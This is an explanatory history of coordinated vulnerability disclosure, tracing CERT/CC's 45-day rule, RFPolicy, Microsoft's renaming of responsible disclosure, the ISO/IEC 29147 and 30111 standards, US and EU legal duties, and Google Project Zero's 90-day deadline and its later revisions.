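# How coordinated vulnerability disclosure became institutionalized, and what AI researchers proposed to copy from it

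## From secret reports to published rules: CERT/CC's 45 days and RFPolicy, 1988 to 2000

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing it later on a schedule that the people involved try to agree on. Responsible disclosure is an older name for much the same practice. International standards, national laws and many software companies' policies now cover it. Hackers and one university institute produced the first written rules, mostly in 1999 and 2000, after a decade of quarrels over who should learn about a flaw first. Since 2019, AI researchers have proposed copying parts of the system.

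In an invented example, a programmer named Ana notices that she can read anyone's inbox in a webmail product by changing one number in the page's address. She has found a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. Ana is the finder, and the company that makes the product is the vendor, a term that also covers volunteers who maintain open-source software. A script that tried every number and copied each inbox would be an exploit. A change to the code that made the server check who is asking would be a patch.

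If Ana tells only the vendor, the vendor can put off a fix, because a patch takes engineering time and customers won't leave over a flaw they don't know about. Users can't protect themselves, and someone else may find the same flaw (rediscovery) and secretly exploit it. If Ana publishes everything immediately, which is called full disclosure, users can stop using the product and the vendor has to act, but attackers can read the post too, before a patch exists. An embargo is a compromise in which those who know about the flaw keep quiet for a period. A disclosure deadline ends the embargo after a set number of days, whether or not a patch is ready. Ana can also send the report to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to vendors and may publish them. Even after a patch is released, attackers can exploit the flaw during the patch gap, the time before users install the patch.

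### CERT and its critics

The first coordinator was set up in response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The worm hit about 6,000 computers in November 1988, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). William Scherlis of DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped coordinate the response for 72 hours and afterwards proposed a standing team called the "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the worm, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to go ahead. In December, DARPA (1988) announced the team as the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination center (CERT/CC) at the institute.

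Most of the announcement concerned emergencies, but DARPA also wanted the team to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, a task that made CERT/CC a coordinator. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep in-house experts on every kind of system.

Paul Vixie, a programmer who admitted that the last major hole CERT had reported was one of his own, described how this worked in practice on the Bugtraq mailing list (Vixie, 1994). Attackers usually found a hole first, and many of them used it before a defender noticed and told CERT. CERT then told the vendors, some of whom prepared a patch while others ignored the message. Next, CERT announced that the hole existed, with pointers to patches and workarounds but no details. The remaining attackers learned about it then, and defenders were the last to work out what it had been. Vixie wanted defenders to learn sooner,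 but he saw no way to inform only them, or enough of them to matter, so he thought CERT's approach came close to doing the least evil. This is a strong argument for caution even if vendors can't be trusted, because attackers can use details immediately, while defenders can use them only if there is something they can do.

Scott Chasin had founded Bugtraq in November 1993 because he was dissatisfied with this arrangement. Members could post vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded, and by February 2000 the list had more than 40,000 subscribers. Dave Wagner explained their complaint on another list, Cypherpunks, in the 1990s. CERT normally waited for a patch before it published, but since nobody knew about the hole, nobody could press the vendor to fix it. Wagner called this "a vicious cycle", because no patch came and CERT stayed silent.

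Alfred Huger, who worked for a security company that wrote its own advisories, complained in a Bugtraq thread called *CERT does it again* that CERT and similar teams were badly understaffed and that vendors brushed them off just as they did ordinary users (Huger, 1997). He added that vendors' security contacts often had no authority to order a fix. He also accused CERT of habitually failing to credit finders, which looked to him like plagiarism because CERT was based at a university. He advised going to the vendor, fixing the flaw yourself or going public.

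People also disagreed about whether to publish exploits along with the flaws. In *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000), Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, defended the practice, arguing that an exploit is often the clearest explanation of a problem and that some vendors will not act without proof that someone could use the flaw. Marcus Ranum, who ran a company that made intrusion-detection software, had told the Black Hat conference that July that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", attackers who run other people's tools without understanding them. Both claims can be true, because a published exploit can push a vendor to act and also give attackers code to use.

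### RFPolicy

In June 2000 a hacker and security consultant known as rain forest puppy posted a set of disclosure rules to Bugtraq. *Three Minutes with Rain Forest Puppy* (Zetter, 2001) describes him as a twenty-something from Chicago. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) explains that vendors kept protesting that they had never had a chance, or appealed to an "unwritten" standard of notice. He responded by writing a standard down and announcing that he would follow it, without asking anyone else to.

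RFPolicy had at least one predecessor, although a commentary from the University of Fribourg describes it as known for being the first attempt to formalise disclosure to vendors. On 10 September 1999, Simple Nomad (1999), of the hacker group Nomad Mobile Research Centre, published a one-paragraph policy because vendors kept asking how the group handled bugs. The group would give vendors a month's notice of very serious problems and a week to respond to anything else. The timetable would change if attackers were already using the flaw, someone had already reported it to the vendor, or another finder published it. Unlike RFPolicy, the paragraph had no rules on credit or on what a vendor owed the finder after answering.

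Version 1 of RFPolicy gave the vendor two working days to acknowledge the report and then required a five-day wait before publication. Koch (2000), in *Hacking For The Common Good?*, presented the five days as the time allowed for a finished fix. Koch put the policy to Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who called it "pretty good" but thought the periods too short. She also feared that a demand for credit and compensation could look like extortion, and asked about publishing exploit tools. Rain forest puppy replied that a vendor who could not finish in five days only had to keep talking seriously with the finder. He said that by credit he meant what academics give each other in footnotes, and by compensation he meant things like software updates and membership of invitation-only lists. On exploits, he said that clients put off fixing a flaw until they heard that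 it was in exploitable form, and that withholding the code would delay attackers only for the 24 hours it takes to write it.

After more than 400 suggestions from readers he issued version 2 on 17 October 2000. Its procedure, as set out by rain forest puppy (2000), in *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, runs like this:

- **First contact.** The finder looks for the right address in the product's documentation or on the vendor's web site, and failing that writes to five standard addresses, such as "security-alert" and "support" at the vendor's domain. The email starts the clock. An automatic reply does not count as an answer.
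- **Five working days.** The vendor has five working days, by the finder's calendar, to respond. If nothing comes, the finder "should disclose". If the vendor does respond, the finder decides whether to wait, and the decision should rest on the conversation between them.
- **Duties during the wait.** The vendor sends a status report at least every five working days, and it is not the finder's job to chase one. The finder helps to reproduce the problem, and ought to hold off if the vendor gives feasible reasons for needing time. A silence of more than five working days frees the finder to publish.
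- **Publication.** Finder and vendor should preferably publish the problem and the fix together. If a third party publishes first, the two discuss where the fix stands, and the finder may then go ahead. If the vendor releases the patch or any other information about the flaw, the finder may publish as well.
- **Credit.** The vendor should name the finder. One who fails to do so may find that the same person ignores the policy next time. The text strongly discourages payment in money, because it could look like extortion.

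Version 2 replaced version 1's two-day limit with a single period of five days. It also added a duty to stay in contact and rules for a flaw that becomes public early. In the announcement, rain forest puppy described the changes as "Less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication."

RFPolicy still set no final deadline. A vendor who cooperated was to get as long as the work needed, "within fair reason", and the finder judged what was fair. The policy also set no limit on what the finder could publish. If anything, it favoured publishing everything, on the grounds that a vague warning only sends other researchers looking for the hole, and they may follow no policy at all. In November, rain forest puppy wrote that the policy still had many shortcomings and was only one suggested way of dealing with a vendor.

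### The 45-day policy

By then CERT/CC had changed its disclosure policy. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability handling team, announced the new rule on 3 October 2000 on Bugtraq, the mailing list that CERT's critics had built. Under the *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed.

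CERT/CC (2000) qualifies "every" almost immediately. CERT/CC is likely to publish sooner if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw or if the threat is especially serious, and it allows more time if the repair requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It passes the report to the vendors as soon as practical, warns them before it publishes, and negotiates other dates where required, but it makes the final decision based on "the best interests of the community overall". It includes the vendor's side even when the vendor disputes its assessment. It also credits finders publicly unless they ask otherwise, which answered Huger's earlier complaint.

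CERT/CC would still not distribute exploits, because in its experience they hurt far more people than they benefit. It called 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" and thought a shorter one would not realistically help. It based this judgement on experience and offered no data. Its reason for having a deadline at all was closer to Bugtraq's thinking. It argued that without a responsible outlet, finders often feel they have to go public to coerce the vendor.

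The policy also widened the range of vulnerabilities CERT/CC published. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported that CERT/CC had not previously disclosed unpatched flaws. According to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*, it had issued 17 advisories in 1999, while SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, had posted 575 vulnerability reports. CERT/CC continued to issue advisories for the most serious problems and added more frequent vulnerability notes for the rest.

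Software makers who wanted flaws kept secret until a patch was ready objected that open discussion would give attackers a source of new exploits. Some finders and their allies thought 45 days was far too long. "The bad guys don't need 45 days," said Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. Levy called the policy a step in the right direction, but noted that three of CERT's last four advisories had linked to SecurityFocus, where readers could find the details CERT withheld. That same week, the Bulgarian bug hunter Georgi Guninski published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours. The column in Route Fifty (2001) judged the policy a well-crafted attempt at a compromise between the two sides.

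The camps were already moving closer together. In September 2000 SecurityFocus, where Huger now worked, had changed a service that helped Bugtraq's readers with their findings. Huger (2000) wrote in *Policy Addition to VulnHelp* that the aim was to keep people who worked with vendors from losing credit for a discovery.

The security company NGSS later stopped sending reports to CERT/CC after learning that CERT/CC had warned paying sponsors about six flaws before patches existed, according to *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*. NGSS had not known about this practice and had no say over who was told, though an embargo depends on everyone who is told keeping the secret. The current version of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states that sponsors may be told early, along with vendors, trusted experts and critical infrastructure sites thought to be at risk. It keeps the 45-day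 period in nearly the same words as in 2000, but its promise of coverage is weaker, since CERT/CC now states that it may decline to coordinate or publish a report.

Of the two rules of October 2000, RFPolicy counts how long the vendor has been silent, and CERT/CC's policy counts the days since the report. If Ana's vendor never answers, she publishes after about a week under RFPolicy, while CERT/CC publishes after six and a half weeks under its own rule. If the vendor writes every Friday with a plausible excuse but fixes nothing, RFPolicy may never produce a publication date unless Ana loses patience, while CERT/CC's deadline still arrives on day 45. If the vendor is working hard and needs 60 days, Ana can wait under RFPolicy, but CERT/CC will publish 15 days before the patch unless it grants an exception. An insincere vendor can easily satisfy a silence rule. A calendar rule works without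 anyone having to judge the vendor's sincerity, but it sometimes penalizes vendors who are working honestly on a fix. Google's Project Zero later adopted a calendar rule too, with a 90-day deadline.

### Did publication make vendors patch faster?

Both rules assume that a vendor who expects publication will work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), the best-known test of this assumption, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. It estimated that once a vulnerability was public, a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. If that chance were constant over time, a vendor who would have taken 50 days on average would take a little over 20. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source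 ones. Vendors were slower when a flaw had been disclosed by a route other than CERT/CC, which is hard to reconcile with Huger's claim that CERT had no more influence over vendors than an ordinary user, at least for the years after the new policy.

The result supports the premise but does not quite prove it. The timing of publication was not random, and flaws that finders publish early may differ from the rest in ways the records miss. CERT/CC also chose which cases to take on, so some of its apparent influence may reflect that choice. More importantly, the headline figure concerns publication that has already happened, whereas a deadline would work through the prospect of publication. The inference from one to the other is plausible, because a vendor who will have to hurry on day 46 has a reason to start earlier. A study of release dates also cannot show whether hurried patches were good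 or whether users installed them.

Publication may also increase attacks, which was the harm Ranum had in mind. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) presents a simple model in which publication can either increase or reduce attacks. Let *n* be the share of users whose systems contain the flaw and *θ* the share who have patched. An attacker who launches *k* attacks at random can expect *kn*(1 − *θ*) successes, and attacks only if the value of those successes exceeds the cost of getting an exploit plus the cost of the attacks. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and can make exploits cheaper. But it also prompts users to take precautions, which lowers *n*, and a patch raises *θ*.

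To see which effect was larger, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, so anything that reaches them is suspect. They counted attacks on 328 vulnerabilities over nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Attacks spiked when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published before, probably because attackers used the patch to find the flaw before most users had installed it. These results favour publication, but the evidence is thin. The secret group had 38 vulnerabilities in the first period and only five in the last, and honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

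*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. The total number of attacks did not change, but earlier attacks can still do more damage because fewer machines have been patched.

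The two attack studies are compatible, because one compares public flaws with secret ones and the other compares two ways of making flaws public. Together with the patching study, they support giving vendors some notice before publication and limiting the detail published, which was roughly CERT/CC's policy in 2000. In a 2004 theoretical paper, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu similarly concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is optimal, and that a well-chosen window can push vendors to deliver patches in time. But Eric Rescorla argued that same year that if finding and fixing flaws one at a time barely improves the software, disclosing them does more harm than good, however many days the vendor gets.

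## From responsible to coordinated disclosure: Microsoft, the ISO/IEC standards and the law, 2001 to 2026

In October 2001, a year after CERT/CC announced its 45-day limit, Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed finders for part of the damage that computer worms had done that year. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) pointed out that Code Red, Nimda and three other worms all used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some even reused the published file names and exploit code. Culp asked finders to do what he thought most of them already did: tell the vendor, work with it while it prepared a patch, and then publish which products had the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how users could protect themselves. He asked them not to publish instructions for exploiting the flaw.

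Culp also disputed the usual reasons for publishing exploits. He argued that administrators can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, and that exploits had not frightened users into patching, since the worms spread even though vendors had already released the relevant patches, sometimes a year before. But if the patches were already out, no rule about waiting for the vendor would have stopped these worms, which weakens his case. His evidence concerns how much detail to publish during the patch gap and has little bearing on how long a finder should wait for a patch that hasn't come. He proposed no deadline for vendors. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

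### Writing down "responsible disclosure"

At a Microsoft conference that November, Microsoft, the security consultancy @stake and several other vendors called for a formal process. Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of @stake then drafted one. In February 2002 they submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the Internet.

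*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) used "responsible" to mean following a formal, repeatable process, and it placed most of its firm requirements on vendors. A vendor had to accept reports from people who weren't customers, confirm receipt within seven days, and credit finders who followed the process. If other vendors used the same code, it had to warn them or tell a coordinator. It was supposed to send a status report every seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30 days, and if it failed, it had to give the finder specific reasons. Christey and Wysopal had considered allowing five business days for the first reply. RFPolicy counted in business days, but they decided against it because working weeks and holidays differ between countries.

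The finder's duties were mostly recommendations. The finder should check that the flaw was real, give the vendor everything needed to reproduce it, including any exploit, and bring in a coordinator if the vendor stopped answering. The vendor could ask for a grace period of up to 30 days for users to install the patch, during which the finder would withhold details that might help attackers.

Under this draft, a finder could publish without a patch and still count as responsible. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder was to announce the flaw together with a coordinator. But the finder was also supposed to grant extensions to any vendor acting in good faith, and the draft, like RFPolicy, set no final limit on extensions.

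The two withdrew the draft in March. Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, reported complaints that its definition of responsible disclosure was too narrow and that its wording let vendors discourage disclosure. According to a message Christey sent that December, the IETF objected because many people in its security advisory group doubted whether a body for technical protocols should adopt "human practices". He added that even the 30 days' notice had been controversial, since some researchers wanted less and some vendors wanted more.

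The vendors went ahead without the IETF. The Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), a group of software and security companies that included Microsoft and @stake, grew out of the same November conference. In its draft, OIS asked researchers to voluntarily keep their findings quiet and follow a strict protocol with vendors, according to *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003). The first full version appeared in July 2003. It gave vendors seven days to acknowledge a report and treated 30 days as a starting point for negotiating a fix. Finders were to wait 30 days after the patch before releasing details an attacker could use.

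Researchers mostly disliked it. Dave Aitel, who had worked at @stake and now ran his own security company, said in *OIS Fights Internet Danger* (Fisher, 2004) that the group's purpose was to push out researchers who didn't comply, and that it wanted Congress to turn the guidelines into law. Wysopal replied that the document explicitly opposed legislation and that the group didn't claim to know the best way of doing this.

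Over the following years, the term "responsible disclosure" lost the obligations that Christey and Wysopal had attached to it. In 2010 Katie Moussouris, a security strategist at Microsoft, wrote that most vendors defined it to mean that the finder reports the issue only to the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. That definition did not include the 30-day period or a coordinator.

### The summer of 2010

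On Saturday 5 June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP. An attacker could use it to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Microsoft confirmed receipt the same day. Ormandy said he then tried to get Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days. According to Threatpost's *MS Patch Tuesday*, Microsoft said it had told him on Monday that it was investigating and couldn't discuss a schedule until the end of the week. Microsoft (2010) noted that he published the details and a working exploit on Wednesday evening.

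Ormandy (2010), in *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*, argued that quick publication was best for security because attackers had targeted this component several times and might well have studied it already. He included a workaround and an unofficial fix. He wrote that Microsoft would have ignored him if he had reported the underlying bug without an exploit, and he called "responsible disclosure" PR speak for keeping bugs secret. He said he spoke only for himself, but much of the press named his employer.

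Microsoft complained that it had been given less than four days' notice and that publication "makes broad attacks more likely", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher*. At that point it knew of no attacks. By early July attackers had used the flaw against more than 10,000 machines, according to Microsoft figures reported in *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues* (Prince, 2010). Some researchers took Ormandy's side. A group calling itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective, which shares its initials with Microsoft's response centre, published another Windows flaw to protest the company's treatment of him.

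Microsoft released the patch on 13 July (*MS10-042*, 2010). It told Threatpost that it had been aiming for August and had hurried because of the attacks. Microsoft normally issues patches on the second Tuesday of the month, which in August was the 10th, 66 days after the report. The schedule Microsoft had in mind and the one Ormandy wanted may therefore have differed by less than a week.

Both camps could cite the episode in their favor. Publication seems to have brought the patch forward by four weeks, but it also gave attackers a working method for attacking users who had no patch. Ormandy's argument depended on whether attackers knew of the flaw before 9 June, and no later evidence settled that.

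On 20 July, a week after the patch, Google proposed a general rule in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). It complained that vendors increasingly invoked "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers with the same tools rediscovered the flaws. Google suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a genuinely critical flaw in widely used software. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder would publish an analysis and any workarounds. The deadline could be shorter if attackers already knew of the flaw and longer if the fix meant changing a design. Google expected finders to hold it to the same standard and admitted that it had missed reasonable deadlines itself.

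In September it clarified that it had based the 60 days on how long users should go uninformed before they were better off knowing enough to switch a service off or restrict access to it. It said the limit was not a punishment for slow vendors, and it accepted that some bugs take longer to fix. Unlike the argument about pressure on vendors, this argument about users holds even when a vendor is working as fast as possible. It is weaker for home users, who mostly can't judge or apply a workaround.

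### Microsoft changes the name

Microsoft made its own announcement two days after Google, on 22 July. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defined the practice in two parts:

- **The normal case.** The finder reports to the vendor, to CERT/CC or another coordinator, or to a private service that will pass the report on. The vendor then gets an opportunity to diagnose the flaw and offer "fully tested updates, workarounds, or other corrective measures" before anyone publishes detailed information.
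- **Flaws already under attack.** Details may come out before the patch, with finder and vendor working together as closely as possible so that users get consistent advice. The emphasis is on how to protect oneself.

Moussouris explained the reasoning in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation had suggested the name to her, and Wysopal, who co-wrote the 2002 draft, had recently written that "responsible" was too loaded. She wrote that the finder and vendor "should try to agree" on timing. She asked finders to be flexible, because a failure in even 1% of an update's tests could affect millions of customers. If a vendor would not respond at all, she suggested publishing an advisory with limited details and no exploit before resorting to full disclosure.

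She defended using attacks as the trigger for early publication because many independent observers can see them. But Microsoft conceded in the companion announcement that limited attacks might be happening without its knowledge. It judged that publication raised the risk more than those hidden attacks did. Google gave more weight to the hidden attacks, so it wanted a deadline that applied whether or not anyone had detected an attack. Neither company published data that would show which risk was greater.

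Mike Reavey, who directed the response centre, said coordinated disclosure "is the same thing as responsible disclosure, just renamed" (Computerworld, *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*). He denied that the Ormandy affair had prompted the change, and he rejected Google's 60 days, arguing that no single timeline fits every issue and that an update that doesn't work protects nobody. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, agreed with him, noting that large organisations often need six months to install a patch after its release. That delay is a good reason to withhold exploits for a while after a patch, but less clearly a reason to give the vendor more time to produce one.

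The rename did have some effect. Dino Dai Zovi, an independent researcher who wanted Microsoft to adopt the 60 days, was still pleased that it had dropped the old term, which implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. Microsoft also invited people who practised full disclosure to contact it first, though it still held that they put customers at unnecessary risk. The invitation was easier to accept once Microsoft had stopped calling them irresponsible. Since "coordinated" describes a way of working and leaves the date open, finders with fixed deadlines could later use the word too, as Google's Project Zero did.

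The security researcher Dan Kaminsky thought the timeline was the fundamental question, but Microsoft left it out of both the original policy and the revision. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Updates Vulnerability Disclosure Policies* reported that Microsoft now required its staff to report flaws they found in other companies' products, and that some security experts still wanted a concrete timeframe for fixes.

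### The two standards

Meanwhile an international committee was drafting standards for the practice under ISO and IEC, which jointly publish international standards for information technology. Its draft was originally called "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure", but by July 2010 the drafters had dropped "Responsible" from the title. Moussouris helped edit the two standards that resulted. Editors work national members' comments into the text, but they can't approve a standard themselves, because publication requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote.

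ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes*, in October 2013 and ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure*, in February 2014. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories, which tell users about a flaw and its remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers what the vendor does between those steps, and it applies even when the vendor's own testers found the flaw.

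Suppose Ana, the finder in the earlier example, writes to the webmail company. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the company receives and acknowledges her message and keeps in touch with her. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how its staff verify the flaw, develop and release a remedy, and follow up. ISO/IEC 29147 applies again when the company tells its users.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147, the disclosure standard, dates from October 2018, and that of ISO/IEC 30111, the handling standard, from October 2019. Both are second editions and contain requirements as well as recommendations, while the first editions offered guidelines. The only element that ISO/IEC 29147 requires in a vendor's policy is a preferred way to make contact. It recommends other elements, including what a report should contain, which products the policy covers, how the vendor will communicate and how it will recognise finders. ISO/IEC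 30111 covers the organisation behind the policy: leadership, a response team, the duties of product divisions and customer support, confidentiality, and flaws in components from suppliers.

Neither standard gives finders a date for disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147, the disclosure standard, lists a timeline as an optional element of a policy, and its introduction states that no single process can apply to every case. Both standards are also voluntary. ISO describes the disclosure standard as applicable to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". ISO confirmed the current edition of that standard in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. It marked the handling standard for revision in September 2025.

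### Duties to listen and duties to tell

Starting in 2020, governments made parts of coordinated disclosure compulsory. Some of the new rules require organisations to accept reports from finders. Others require them to tell the authorities what they know, which the guidelines of the 2000s never required.

The US began by requiring organizations to accept vulnerability reports. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave federal civilian agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy. The policy had to name the systems that outsiders may test, explain how to report, and promise not to pursue legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow it. An agency may ask a finder to stay quiet for a reasonable, limited time, but it may not otherwise restrict what the finder tells others. The directive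 goes further than ISO/IEC 29147, which treats legal considerations as optional.

The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which became law that December, tied vulnerability disclosure to government purchasing. It directed the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for handling vulnerability reports about government systems, including connected devices, and to align them as far as practicable with ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. Since December 2022, agencies may not buy or use a connected device that would prevent them from following the resulting rules, unless a waiver applies. The Act places no duty on manufacturers that have no government customers.

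The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 placed duties on governments as well as companies. Each member state must designate a national incident response team as coordinator, and people can report flaws to it anonymously. The team contacts vendors, helps finders and negotiates disclosure timelines, as CERT/CC does. Organisations in important sectors must include vulnerability handling and disclosure in their security measures. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, but this duty doesn't cover flaws that have caused no incident.

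The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must also send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Under the Act's timetable, these reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. Most of the rest, including the duty to have a disclosure policy, applies from 11 December 2027.

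The trigger for reporting is close to the one Microsoft chose in 2010. If Ana privately reports a flaw in a home router and the manufacturer has no reliable evidence of an attack, it must handle her report but does not have to tell the authorities.

Once attackers exploit a flaw, officials may learn of it before a patch exists. In an open letter of October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected that government bodies would accumulate a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use. The final text lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. Fewer people then know about the flaw before it is made public, but the first team still gets the warning within a day.

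The Act requires manufacturers to disclose a flaw publicly once a security update is available, but lets them delay in justified cases so that users can install the update first. It does not specify how many days a manufacturer has to release the update, or when a finder may publish without one.

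## Project Zero's fixed deadline and its shortening, 2014 to 2026

No standard or law set when a finder may publish without a patch, so finders kept choosing their own dates. Project Zero, a Google team that looks full time for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gave every vendor 90 days before publishing. Evans (2014) announced the team that July. Some Google employees had already been doing such work part-time, which had led to the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software. Evans wanted to protect people such as human rights activists, whom attackers were targeting through flaws unknown to vendors. The team would report each flaw only to the software's vendor and log it in a database that would later open to the public, so anyone could check how long the vendor had taken.

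For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019). The new 90-day limit was a compromise. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, and HP's Zero Day Initiative had just cut its own limit from 180 days to 120, according to eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions* (2015). Google (2015) called 90 days "middle-of-the-road" and offered no calculation behind it. The limit was longer than the 60 days Google had proposed for critical flaws in 2010. It also applied to Google's own Chrome and Android teams, which gave competitors less reason to suspect favouritism.

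Project Zero thought publishing a few unpatched flaws did little harm. Its reports usually covered only one of the several flaws that an attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually find a substitute for the published flaw. This argument assumes that few people can turn a report into a working attack, and that vendors will have fixed nearly everything by the deadline.

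### The dispute with Microsoft

On 30 September 2014 Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1. Microsoft had not released a patch by 30 December, so the report became public automatically. Microsoft played down the danger, saying an attacker would first need a valid login on the machine. Ben Hawkes of Project Zero defended the deadline in the comments under the bug report. According to eWeek, he argued that it stops vendors from withholding details indefinitely and lets customers press for a faster response.

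Google published another Windows flaw on 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft was due to patch it, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait for the patch. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's response centre, complained in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

Betz repeated Microsoft's argument from 2010 that no single timeline fits every flaw. He also wrote that most customers can do nothing until an update arrives, and that attackers almost never exploit privately reported flaws before the vendor fixes them. If so, a deadline exposes users to a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Google still believed that advanced attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product. As in 2010, neither company gave figures to support its position.

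Within days Google published two more unpatched Windows flaws (Bushell-Embling, 2015, *Google publishes more Windows bugs before a fix*). In February it kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors that named a patch release date within those 14 days. It also moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or US public holiday to the next working day.

The grace period would have covered the flaw published on 11 January. Microsoft had already scheduled that patch, so publishing two days early could hardly have sped it up. The only benefit was to show other vendors that Google would enforce its deadline, and a short extension tied to a firm date does little to weaken that credibility.

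### When to publish after a patch

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published a flaw's details when the vendor fixed it or on day 90, whichever came first. Some vendors objected that this happened before most users had installed the patch. Others found it hard to predict when the team would consider a flaw fixed, because individual researchers decided. Project Zero also worried about hurried patches that left the underlying problem in place. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

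For flaws reported from 1 January 2020, Project Zero waited the full 90 days before publishing details, even if the vendor patched the flaw on day 20, unless both sides agreed to do so sooner. Tim Willis, who announced the change, hoped vendors would patch early to give users more time to install the update, and use the rest of the 90 days to look for related flaws.

Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long vendors took to develop patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had updated. The lockdowns made 2020 a poor year for the trial, but the result suggests that a deadline motivates vendors more than an implied reward for finishing early.

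In April 2021 Project Zero set aside explicit time for installing patches. Under its "90+30" rule, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and if it did, Project Zero kept the details private for 30 days after the release. A vendor could still use the grace period, but Project Zero subtracted those days from the 30. Willis conceded that defenders would have to wait longer for details that help them test patches and detect attacks. He planned to shorten both periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but 90+30 stayed in force until November 2026.

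A chip maker may finish a patch long before phone makers include it in their updates, which leaves users exposed. Project Zero's next change, introduced on 29 July 2025, was to announce, about a week after each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls. Willis explained that year that the notice was meant to let phone makers know to ask for the patch. It contains no technical details. Willis accepted that it would bring unwelcome attention to vendors that don't supply other companies.

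### Did the deadline work?

Some vendors took more than six months to fix a flaw in 2014. By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero had reported, 85% of them within 90 days. Google highlighted a higher figure, 95%, for the 73 flaws reported and fixed since the start of October. That figure is skewed upward because flaws reported after mid-November could be counted only if vendors fixed them in under 90 days.

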